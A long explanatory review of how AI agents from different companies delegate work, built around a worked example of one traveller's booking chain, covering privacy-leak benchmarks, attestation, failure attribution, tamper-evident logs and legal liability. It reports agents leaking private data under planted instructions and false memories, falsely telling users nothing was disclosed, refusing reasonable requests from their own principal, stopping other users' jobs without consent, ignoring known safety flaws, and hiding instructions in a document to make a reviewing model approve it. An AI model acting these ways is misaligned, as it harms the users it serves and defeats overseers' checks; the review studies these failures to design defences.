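*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found lower leak rates in a less hostile test, where one person's agent emailed a request to another person's agent using A2A and real email and note-taking tools. OpenAI's o3 leaked private information in 24.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% in a static version of the test and 26.3% with the live tools but no second agent. The increase over the static version therefore came from the messier search for information, and adding the other party's agent made no clear difference.

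That agent only sent a request and received a reply. Longer conversations give the other side more chances to extract information. In the 4,410 simulated dialogues of *Loose Lips* (2026), leaks by reasoning models rose up to threefold as conversations lengthened from one turn to six. The study used open-weight models and only tested conversations between two agents.

Wang and colleagues also found that recognising private information doesn't stop a model from sharing it. A model that correctly judged information to be sensitive 98% of the time still leaked in 33% of cases when it had a task to do. Their remedy makes the agent list each piece of information it is about to send, with its subject, recipient and conditions for sharing, and decide whether each disclosure is appropriate. This cut o3's leaks in the two-agent test to between 6.7% and 8.7%.

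Ana can't rely on A to tell her afterwards what it disclosed. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse websites and reveal facts about their users through what they click. For example, opening the guide for one subscription plan reveals which plan the user has. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told its user that it had disclosed no personal details. These agents were dealing with websites, not other agents, but B could learn about Ana in the same way if A asked only for step-free rooms.

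### Whether later models do better

Nobody seems to have published ConVerse results for the models of late 2026, but *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a different setting. Each agent represents one user in online groups and workplaces, where it has to protect its user's information and other people's. The 208 scenarios include direct pressure, instructions planted in documents, false memories, and harmless-looking steps that together move information to the wrong place. In about half of the 13 combinations of model and harness, the agent disclosed protected information in more than 58% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw harness to 96% for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in Hermes. Twelve of the 13 combinations completed more than 85% of the legitimate tasks.

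GPT-5.6 Sol's 41% in the Codex harness doesn't show progress over GPT-5's 88.5% in ConVerse, because the tasks and attacks differ. Rates also varied by harness. Sol's was 55% in Hermes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was 53% in OpenClaw and 77% in Hermes. A company that checks only which model its partner uses will therefore miss much of what determines how well the partner's agent protects information. Instructions were also unreliable, since a reminder to respect boundaries cut DeepSeek's rate from 83% to 59% in OpenClaw but had no effect in Hermes.

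Chen and colleagues also changed the groups partway through. Agents leaked about as often after a sharing arrangement ended (69% of scenarios) as after one began (68%). An assistant with the same weakness might keep answering B's questions after Ana cancelled her trip.

Agents can also fail their principals by refusing too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tested 13 models in conversations with someone whose interests opposed their principal's. Nine failed in 20% of runs or fewer, and three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principal. GPT-5 was one of those three and had a 93% failure rate on a later set of tasks, even though it leaked more than any other model in ConVerse. This is probably because the test named the facts to withhold, whereas ConVerse left the assistant to pick them out of a user's emails. The paper's loyalty instructions and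 extra training could reduce leaks or refusals, but reducing one increased the other.

*DelegateEval* proposes a way to evaluate platforms on which professionals run agents for outside clients, but Li and colleagues haven't yet built the dataset or tested any models, so the paper adds no evidence on this question. Their account of the roles is still useful because they require separate permission to use a client's material for the current task, to keep it for later tasks, and to train a model on it. Ana might let her passport be used for the current task but refuse to have it kept or used for training.

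### One agent each or one for everyone

Conflicting interests can also damage the result when nobody is malicious. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator serving all of them. Its 77 scenarios covered researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients competing for appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking travel together. Up to five models were tested in each setting. The table shows the average results for two of the models, as a share of the best possible outcome, when team members could message one another.

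| Setting | Opus 5, one for everyone | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Opus 5 agents never did, yet their teams still reached less than half the coordinator's score. Many agents in large teams did nothing. In the joint bookings, the user's request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had often committed before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its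 messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95%, above the coordinator.

This is indirect evidence about Ana's chain, because the agents worked side by side on a shared resource and none of them engaged another. The most effective repairs also relied on someone who could instruct every agent or change the shared platform, and no one has that power over both A and B. A single coordinator couldn't easily replace A and B either, since it would have to know both Ana's spending limit and the agency's lowest price.

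### More than one principal crossing

All these experiments involve only one boundary between principals or place the agents side by side. The closest exception is in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), where a medical claim passes from a reimbursement client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's and an insurer's. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. In a separate test, the researchers had the hospital's agent raise the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's checks accepted it. The hospital held the secret key that the parties shared to protect the authorisation, so it could produce valid evidence for the new amount. The test shows what a dishonest agent in the middle of a chain could do, but the researchers scripted the change and didn't test whether a language model working for the hospital would make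 it.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) gives language models separate interests as they manage successive stages of a simulated supply chain and order stock from one another. When the agents couldn't see one another's information, improving one upstream agent lowered its costs but raised the chain's total costs. Sharing information removed this conflict. However, the agents were ordering stock and had no client's instructions to preserve.

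No published experiment seems to have tested language models carrying one person's task across two or more principal crossings. Results for the handoff from A to B can't simply be applied to the handoff from B to C, because the interests at the two handoffs interact. If the insurer pays the agency a commission, B gains when C sells Ana a policy she doesn't need, and has no reason to object. But the agency may also want Ana to book with it again, in which case B could protect her from C better than A could. Experiments that end at B can't show which effect is stronger.

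## How work is checked and failures are traced

Suppose the insurer issues Ana's policy and the agency tells the assistant company that it is in place. The assistant company has a contract with the agency but none with the insurer, so it can't demand to see the insurer's records. The agency may not even want to reveal which insurer it uses, in case the assistant company goes to that insurer directly next time.

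When agent A delegates work to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work. B monitors C and sends A its own progress update along with an attestation, a short, cryptographically signed report on C's work. A then has to judge how well B monitors its suppliers instead of judging C's work, and a trusted third party can certify B's monitoring. C can monitor D in the same way, so each agent only has to watch the next one.

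### What B's signature proves

Suppose the report reads "Insurance issued, quality score 0.87". If the signature is valid, A knows that someone with the agency's signing key produced the report and that nobody has changed it since. Unless the key was stolen, the agency can't later deny making the statement.

The statement may still be false. B may never have opened the policy, and A doesn't know what the score measures. The report could also leave out D, or an insurer that refused to cover Ana. It can't establish which model did the work either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the credentials that identify running software in cloud systems show only which machine or container is running, not which model is inside or how it behaves.

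A careless B and a careful B can therefore send identical reports. To tell them apart, the assistant company needs some evidence that doesn't come from B. Suppose 10% of C's policies lack the cover that the customer asked for, and a careful B would get nine in ten of these corrected. The assistant company picks 20 of its customers' policies at random and has an expert read them. If B signs everything unread, the chance of finding at least one bad policy is

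$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

Even if B is careful, 1% of policies are faulty, and the chance of finding a faulty one is about 18%. One bad policy is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that B was careless.

Collusion is harder to detect because B can try to hide the evidence. If C pays B to approve its policies, B will sign whatever C sends. Random checks still work as long as B can't choose or alter the policies in the sample. Certification gives less protection, since the agency could change B's instructions the day after the certifier's visit.

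Tomašev and colleagues also propose that B forward an attestation signed by C. This gives A some evidence that C made the statement, but it is little help if B and C are colluding. It also conflicts with the agency's wish to hide its supplier, because A needs to know whose signature it is checking. C could sign under a pseudonym, but then A would have to trust someone else to vouch for C.

### Inspection, audit and proof

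Attestation tells A what B found, but somebody still has to examine the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe three main ways to do this.

| Method | Tasks it suits | Example from Ana's trip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | Results that the delegator can see and judge | A looks up the booking reference with the airline | A needs access and enough expertise |
| Third-party audit | Work that needs expert judgement or access to private records | An insurance specialist reads the policy | A has to trust the auditor, and audits cost money |
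| Cryptographic proof | Fixed calculations, especially on private data | C proves that it calculated the premium correctly | The proof covers only the calculation |

The cryptographic method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The insurer could publish its formula for premiums, and C could prove that the formula gives €60 for Ana's medical record without showing B the record. A would still not know whether the record was accurate or the formula fair. Ana also has to judge for herself whether a hotel is pleasant, because there is no formula for that.

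If A automates the inspection by having a language model read the policy, a dishonest supplier could hide instructions in the policy telling the model to approve it.

In a fourth method, several agents judge the result, and those that agree with the majority receive a payment. The payment gives them a reason to be careful if they expect the others to be careful too, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

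Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegate a task only after splitting it into parts that someone can check. For example, "Find Ana a good hotel" might become "find a refundable room near the river for four nights". The whole can still be wrong when every part is correct, so A also has to check the combined result, as with B's and T's separate spending limits.

Under the proposal, the delegatee puts down a deposit that it can lose if the delegator disputes the result within a set period. After that, a newly discovered error affects only its reputation. A wrong flight date is easy to notice in time, but Ana may not discover a gap in her insurance until she falls ill in Porto. The more expensive checks raise prices and cause delays, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that only wealthier users would pay for them. They suggest a minimum level of checking for sensitive tasks, such as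 making payments or handling health data.

### Keeping each delegator responsible

An agent that has been given a job might treat it as finished once it has engaged another agent to do it. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes linked commitments that prevent this. Each commitment records the result the delegator wants, the agreed terms, the current state of the work and what each party must do in that state.

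When B asks C for a policy, the commitment is "requested". B already has to follow it up, but C owes nothing until it accepts and the state changes to "agreed". C then does the work and submits the policy with evidence. The commitment ends only after B checks the policy against the agreed conditions. If C fails, B has to deal with the failure, perhaps by closing the commitment and finding another insurer. B's own commitment to A stays open throughout, even if C fails.

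The researchers tested this on tasks from the Claw-Eval benchmark, dividing the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4, the agents reported every failure they met and changed their approach after 99% of them. Of those changes, 67% solved or got around the problem. Agents using GPTSwarm, an existing method for organising teams of agents, changed their approach after 95% of failures, but only 32.5% of their changes worked.

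The full method scored 72.8 on the tasks, compared with 66.5 for the best alternative. Removing the delegator's explicit responsibility lowered the score to 60.4, while removing the delegatee's responsibility lowered it to 50.4.

These tests counted a failure only when a tool or the surrounding system returned an explicit error. A policy that leaves out Ana's illness produces no error message, so the 99% figure doesn't show how often B would notice such an omission. The tested agents also shared a goal and ran in a single test system, whereas the agency might profit from accepting a poor policy.

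### Teams that check less than one agent

Agents may leave checking to one another if none of them is clearly responsible for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with nine-agent teams running the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming job among eight coders, and all nine worked in a shared set of files.

In the main experiment, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases among the test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

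With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem accounted for 84% of the gap. That share isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the team designs but only observed the agents'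 behavior.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Together these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The lead alone added 26 points, though unevenly, and the document alone added 15. The document seems to have helped by making agents more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more.

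Reviews didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder responsible for the whole program didn't work either. This fits with Nguyen and colleagues' results if the benefit comes from giving a particular agent a particular duty, but the two experiments differ too much to confirm that explanation.

The evidence was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The two-part remedy was again the most reliable. Differences in checking explained only 16% of the gap, and that result wasn't statistically significant. All the models came from Anthropic's Claude family.

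All the agents in these teams had the same owner and worked towards the same goal. Any coder could run the whole program, but no agent in Ana's chain can run the software of all three companies. It would be just as hard to give a safety lead permission to change everyone's work. The poor results for reviews suggest that attestation may also be unreliable, because B's report on C is a kind of review. But B has a reason to be careful that the reviewers lacked, since the agency could lose A's business.

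### Finding the agent and the step that failed

When checking fails, failure attribution means identifying the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the point where failure became inevitable, taking each agent's job into account. If C puts the wrong dates on a policy and B attests to them without doing the check it was supposed to do, the decisive step is B's missed check, and B can be responsible for C's mistake.

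The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) lists the original accuracy in identifying the responsible step as 25.5% in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports much better results. Its method works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs and numbers or phrases that recur in different agents' work. It then gives a language model the relevant steps in detail and a brief overview of the rest. The ranges below cover three models for Who&When and two for LongRCA, a newer benchmark with 1,140 longer runs.

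| Failed runs | Average steps | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 8.7 | 66–71% | 52–55% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 51.6 | 62–66% | 28–33% |
| LongRCA | 156.0 | 52% | 22–24% |

The method had access to the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even so, it picked the wrong step in more than three-quarters of the LongRCA runs.

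A method that identifies the right agent may still miss the step where the error occurred. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a test on the hand-built teams in which GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. A method can also score well by always guessing the positions where a benchmark's errors are most common, such as the early steps, so *Structural Baselines* measures improvement over guesses based on position.

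The labels can be debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer made language models look worse at attribution than they are. *Who&When Pro* avoids some of this ambiguity because each of its 12,326 runs replays a successful run up to a chosen step and then introduces a deliberate error. The benchmark keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) notes that attribution is nearly solved for the single-agent runs, so the multi-agent runs are the hard part.

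These benchmarks provide a single record of the whole run, including the handoffs that Luo and colleagues' method relies on, but nobody has such a record for Ana's chain.

### Logs kept by several owners

Suppose Ana's card shows a non-refundable premium that she never approved. To trace it, an investigator would need matching records from all three companies.

| What each company records | What it helps to establish |
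|---|---|
| A shared ID for the trip, and IDs for each task and the task that led to it | Whether C's work belonged to Ana's trip |
| The individual agent, its model and its configuration | Which copy of C acted, and how the insurer had set it up |
| The full request and the full reply | Whether Ana's condition reached C |
| Each tool call and its result | Whether C charged the card |
| The permissions and approvals that the agent relied on | Whether anyone authorised the charge |

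*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the linked IDs, the identities of both agents, the permissions and the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that an ID should identify an individual agent and not just its type, because the insurer may run many identical copies of C.

Companies are more likely to want to keep full requests private than any other records, yet full requests make a large difference to how accurately failures can be traced. Chen and colleagues tested attribution on 220 failures, first with complete records and then with only the agents' outputs. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. They also judged that people couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. A would have even less information, because it doesn't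 see C's outputs. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect companies to need fuller records than those guaranteed by A2A, whose agents are opaque.

The companies also need a way to show that they haven't altered their logs. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation keeps its own signed log, linking the entries with a hash function $H$, which turns data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry $e_i$ depends on the one before it:

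$$h_i=H(e_i,h_{i-1}).$$

If the agency edits an old entry or deletes one from the middle, the later fingerprints no longer match. But the agency could still cut entries off the end, or rebuild the whole log and sign it again with its own key. One safeguard is to regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider. *InterSAGE* (2026) suggests using a public timestamping service for this. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) would keep signed snapshots of the log, with proof that a particular message was in it and evidence of who delegated what.

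ATI stores only a fingerprint of the details an agent sends to a tool. This keeps Ana's medical information out of the log, but an investigator can't recover the details from the fingerprint. The insurer therefore has to keep the originals and produce them if there is a dispute.

An unaltered log can still be wrong or incomplete. The agency's log might record that A approved the premium, while the assistant company's log contains no such message. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) concludes that neither company's log can settle a conflict like this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) calls for a record of who asked whom that a neutral party can check without trusting either side. The companies could create such a record by signing a receipt for every request and approval they receive. If the agency couldn't produce A's signature on the approval, its log entry would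 be weak evidence. But receipts can't reveal a handoff that both parties kept out of their logs, so B and C could still hide a private arrangement.

In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. *Risks and Controls* recommends assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that companies don't have to identify one agent as the decisive cause of a failure before anyone answers for it.

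## Who is legally responsible when a chain fails

Even if an investigator traces Ana's loss to B, she can't sue B, because software isn't a legal person. It can't own money, make binding promises of its own or appear in court. Her claims are against the people and companies behind the agents.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Similarly, under a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that others share the fault. It is harder to decide which company should be liable for a failure that built up across several of them.

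### Subagents, counterparties and contractors

In law, an agent is a person or company that represents someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. The assistant company can be Ana's agent in this sense, but A can't because it isn't a legal person.

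A subagent is someone an agent appoints to perform duties the agent agreed to perform for its principal. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the agent needs authority to make the appointment. It has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal agrees. It has apparent authority if the principal has given outsiders reason to believe that the principal agrees.

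If Ana lets the assistant company appoint a booking service as a subagent, the service becomes an agent of both Ana and the company. The service must be loyal to Ana and follow her lawful instructions, and it can't take a commission from a hotel without her consent. If the service makes a mistake, the assistant company is responsible to Ana, so she doesn't have to prove which of the two was careless.

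Under California Civil Code § 2351, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent isn't responsible to third persons for the subagent's acts. A hotel harmed by the booking service's mistake therefore can't claim against the assistant company for that mistake alone. If the company appointed the service without authority, then under the neighbouring section the service is the company's own agent and has no legal connection to Ana.

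Most businesses that an agent deals with aren't subagents. A hotel that sells Ana a room is her counterparty. It acts for itself and may charge as much as she will pay, within the limits of contract and consumer law. The hotel's sales representative is its agent and owes it loyalty. An independent contractor works for a customer but decides how to do the work. Some contractors are also agents, such as a lawyer who negotiates for a client, but a translator who only translates a letter usually isn't an agent.

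Control helps separate these roles, but lawyers don't always define it the same way. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.4 Agent and Principal*, the test is whether the principal can control the "manner and means" of the work. The Restatement uses that test to identify employees. Under its test for an agent, according to DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the principal must be able to give instructions along the way and end the agent's authority. Ana can do both through A's settings, but the assistant company chooses the model and the harness, so the company fits the Restatement's definition of an agent better than the jury instruction's.

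The assistant company's terms of service may state that it is not Ana's agent. DeMott explains that such a disclaimer doesn't remove the duty of loyalty if the agreement allows one party to take legally significant action for the other, under the other's control. But a contract can exclude particular decisions from that duty. Auction houses, for example, are agents of the people whose art they sell, but their contracts may let them cancel a sale against the seller's wishes if they doubt who made the work. The assistant company could similarly reserve the right to choose which travel agencies A contacts.

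Applied to Ana's trip, these categories might give the following results.

| Relationship | Likely legal position | Who answers to Ana for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and the assistant company | Principal and agent, or customer and software supplier | The assistant company, subject to its terms and consumer law |
| A to B | The travel agency is a counterparty, but becomes a subagent for anything it has authority to do in Ana's name | The travel agency, and also the assistant company where the agency is a subagent |
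| B to C | The insurer is a counterparty, and the agency may be the insurer's sales agent | The insurer for the policy, the agency for what it told the insurer |
| C to D | One company, so no legal handoff | The insurer |
| A to T | The translation company is a contractor if T only translates, or a subagent if T also agrees terms for Ana | The assistant company, under its contract with Ana or as the appointing agent |

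The same company can therefore change roles during a trip, depending on whether Ana is buying a service from it or empowering it to act for her. A commission is ordinary business when the travel agency sells her a hotel room from its own stock, but when the agency accepts a car-hire contract in her name, it owes her loyalty for that step. Taking a commission from the car-hire firm then breaches that duty unless she consents after learning the material facts.

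### A premium that Ana never approved

In the earlier example of constraint loss, A told B only that Ana would like to hear about non-refundable items, and B told C that she had approved the trip. C then issued a policy and charged her card a non-refundable premium of, say, €60. Whether the policy binds Ana depends first on authority.

The assistant company had no actual authority to buy it, since Ana had told it to ask. Her instruction left no gap on that point, but agents often have to fill gaps in their instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) gives the example of a manager who, at 3 p.m., tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because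 a reasonable person could have understood the instruction that way.

The insurer could argue that it relied on apparent authority. It would have to show that it reasonably believed Ana had agreed, and that this belief was traceable to something Ana herself had said or done. B's message is weak evidence because it came from the travel agency. Her payment credential is better evidence, since she gave A the power to use it. DeMott explains that private limits on an agent's authority may have no effect against an outsider if they contradict what the principal has shown that outsider.

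A narrower credential could therefore help Ana in court as well as at the point of payment. If her token permits only refundable purchases, the insurer can hardly claim that the token seemed to cover a non-refundable one. But if it permits any purchase up to €1,200, she has stated her condition only in a conversation the insurer never saw. Her risk is greater if the seller doesn't know that A is buying for someone else, which can happen because A2A has no standard field for the principal. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that reduce an agent's authority below what the seller would reasonably have expected.

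Ana's withdrawal of permission takes effect between her and the assistant company when the company has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe the authority still exists. If Ana cancels and C accepts a token that still works 20 minutes later, the purchase might bind her. She could also ratify the policy afterwards, for instance by making a claim on it once she knows how C sold it.

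The assistant company might object that it never represented Ana, and that A is a tool she used, like a web browser. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if nobody reviews it. If A is Ana's tool, she would have to accept its messages as her own. But A never told anyone that she had approved the premium. That statement came from B, which belongs to the travel agency, so treating A as a tool doesn't automatically bind her to the policy.

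#### Who can recover from whom

If the policy doesn't bind Ana, the insurer has to return her €60. It may then claim its loss from the travel agency, because under US common law someone who purports to act for another person normally guarantees that they have the authority. The agency could try to recover part of that loss from the assistant company, which weakened Ana's condition before B received it. Its chances would depend on the contract between them and on whether the logs record what A wrote.

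If the policy does bind Ana, she has to look for compensation elsewhere. If the assistant company is her agent, it must stay within its actual authority and follow her lawful instructions, and it is liable to her if it breaches those duties. If it is only her software supplier, she has to rely on her contract with it and on consumer law. Either way, the company is not automatically liable for B's false statement, because the travel agency was a counterparty rather than a subagent when it arranged the policy. Ana would need a separate claim against the agency.

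Ana could also have a much stronger legal position if the travel agency sells policies as the insurer's agent, even though B and C would still be separate AI agents with separate owners. Agency law can attribute to a principal the facts that its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. The insurer may therefore be treated as though it knew that Ana wanted to hear about non-refundable items. It would then find it hard to argue that it reasonably assumed she approved.

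European consumer law leaves a gap for travel insurance. A company that organises a package holiday is responsible for the flights and hotel even when other companies provide them, but this rule doesn't cover travel insurance. Consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a financial contract they made online, but travel policies lasting less than a month are exempt, so Ana has no automatic right to cancel a four-night policy. She may still have a claim if the companies misled her or failed to get the consent they needed.

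Ana could also ask her card issuer for a refund, because EU payment rules generally require one for an unauthorised payment. It is less clear whether this payment counts as unauthorised. The card issuer sees the valid credential Ana gave A, but a later agent used it for a purchase she had told A not to make without asking her.

Larger claims raise other uncertainties. Fraud usually requires intent, and B may have told C something false without anyone at the agency meaning to deceive. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in a 2024 essay that the law should either ascribe intentions to AI software or judge its behaviour by objective standards. The three companies may also be in different countries, and their contracts may specify different governing laws. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability to consumers as wide open. No published ruling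 seems to have applied these rules to a chain of AI agents from several companies.

### Existing rules on passing work along

Some laws already regulate suppliers that pass work to other suppliers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. The controller can approve each one separately or give general permission, in which case the processor must tell the controller about any changes in advance so that it can object.

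The first processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the next one by contract. If the next processor fails to meet them, the first remains fully liable to the controller. This closely resembles subagency, because an intermediary needs permission to pass on the work and stays responsible for the result. But each processor also has its own duties under the GDPR, regardless of its contract.

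The rule fits T well. The assistant company is probably the controller for the messages it sends to T, and the translation company is its processor. If T runs on a model rented from a cloud provider, the translation company needs authorisation to use that provider and is responsible for its failures. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor in such a chain readily available. A2A alone can't provide this information, because it doesn't require an agent to name the agents it engages.

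Article 28 doesn't fit the handoffs to B and C. The travel agency uses Ana's passport number to arrange trips as its own business, so it is probably a controller rather than the assistant company's processor. The insurer is probably a controller for the same reason. Each needs its own legal basis for using Ana's data and has to tell her how it uses them, but the agency doesn't need the assistant company's authorisation under Article 28 to involve the insurer. The rule therefore covers an ownership crossing when the delegatee works on the delegator's behalf, but usually doesn't apply at a principal crossing.

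Article 82 of the GDPR is more useful to Ana if a privacy breach harms her. When several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, she can recover full compensation from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares from them. She still has to show that the company she chose was involved in unlawful processing that caused damage.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms remain fully responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they rely on a technology supplier. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract it and on what conditions. The firm must also assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would make the function harder to monitor or supervise.

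DORA also makes financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. Direct suppliers have rank 1, and subcontractors further along the chain have higher numbers. If the insurer rents C's model from a software company that runs it in another company's data centre, the software company has rank 1 and the data centre's operator has rank 2. Firms have to record only the subcontractors that effectively underpin a service supporting a critical or important function, so the register may leave out parts of the supply chain.

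EU regulators had proposed more detailed duties to monitor the whole chain, but the European Commission rejected them in January 2025 because they went beyond what DORA allowed the regulators to require. The final rules let a financial firm end a contract if the supplier makes important changes to its subcontracting despite the firm's objection. That gives the insurer some power over the companies behind C, but no comparable power over the travel agency, which sends it customers rather than supplying technology.

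### What regulators did in 2026

On 30 October 2026, the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). The four are the CMA (competition and consumer protection), the FCA (financial services), the ICO (information rights) and Ofcom (communications). The statement describes their current work on personal AI agents, explains how existing law and regulation apply to these agents, and sets out how the regulators will work together as use grows. A letter to ministers followed on 16 November, setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such products to market (DRCF, 2026).

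For a single company, the UK's consumer guidance was already clear. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, says a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance itself isn't legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the laws it explains are.

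If Ana lived in Britain, the travel agency could not avoid responsibility for B by blaming the company that built it. The guidance also says that a service that uses an agent to find deals for customers should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. If the assistant company directs Ana to agencies that pay it, this disclosure duty may be easier to enforce than a disputed duty of loyalty. For a loss of €60, a regulator that can act for many customers may also be more useful to her than a lawsuit.

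The guidance covers a business and its own customers, and does not divide responsibility among businesses in a chain. In a statement on the UK launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, the CMA (2026) added that an agent's terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer after discussions with the regulator. Ana's terms might therefore have to make clear whether the assistant company is responsible for B, although the statement doesn't prescribe the answer.

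The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and has described good and poor practice. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that New Zealand businesses remain responsible for AI tools they buy from outside providers. The guidance explains existing law and creates no new duties.

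EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows people to claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data without proving negligence. Ana couldn't use it to recover her €60, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over AI.

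### Liability firebreaks

These rules let the parties decide in advance who will pay when a long chain fails. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent either assumes all liability for what happens further down the chain or stops and asks for fresh approval. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or sending an external email, than for reversible ones. In Ana's chain, the agency could let B make refundable bookings freely but require it to stop for approval before buying a non-refundable policy.

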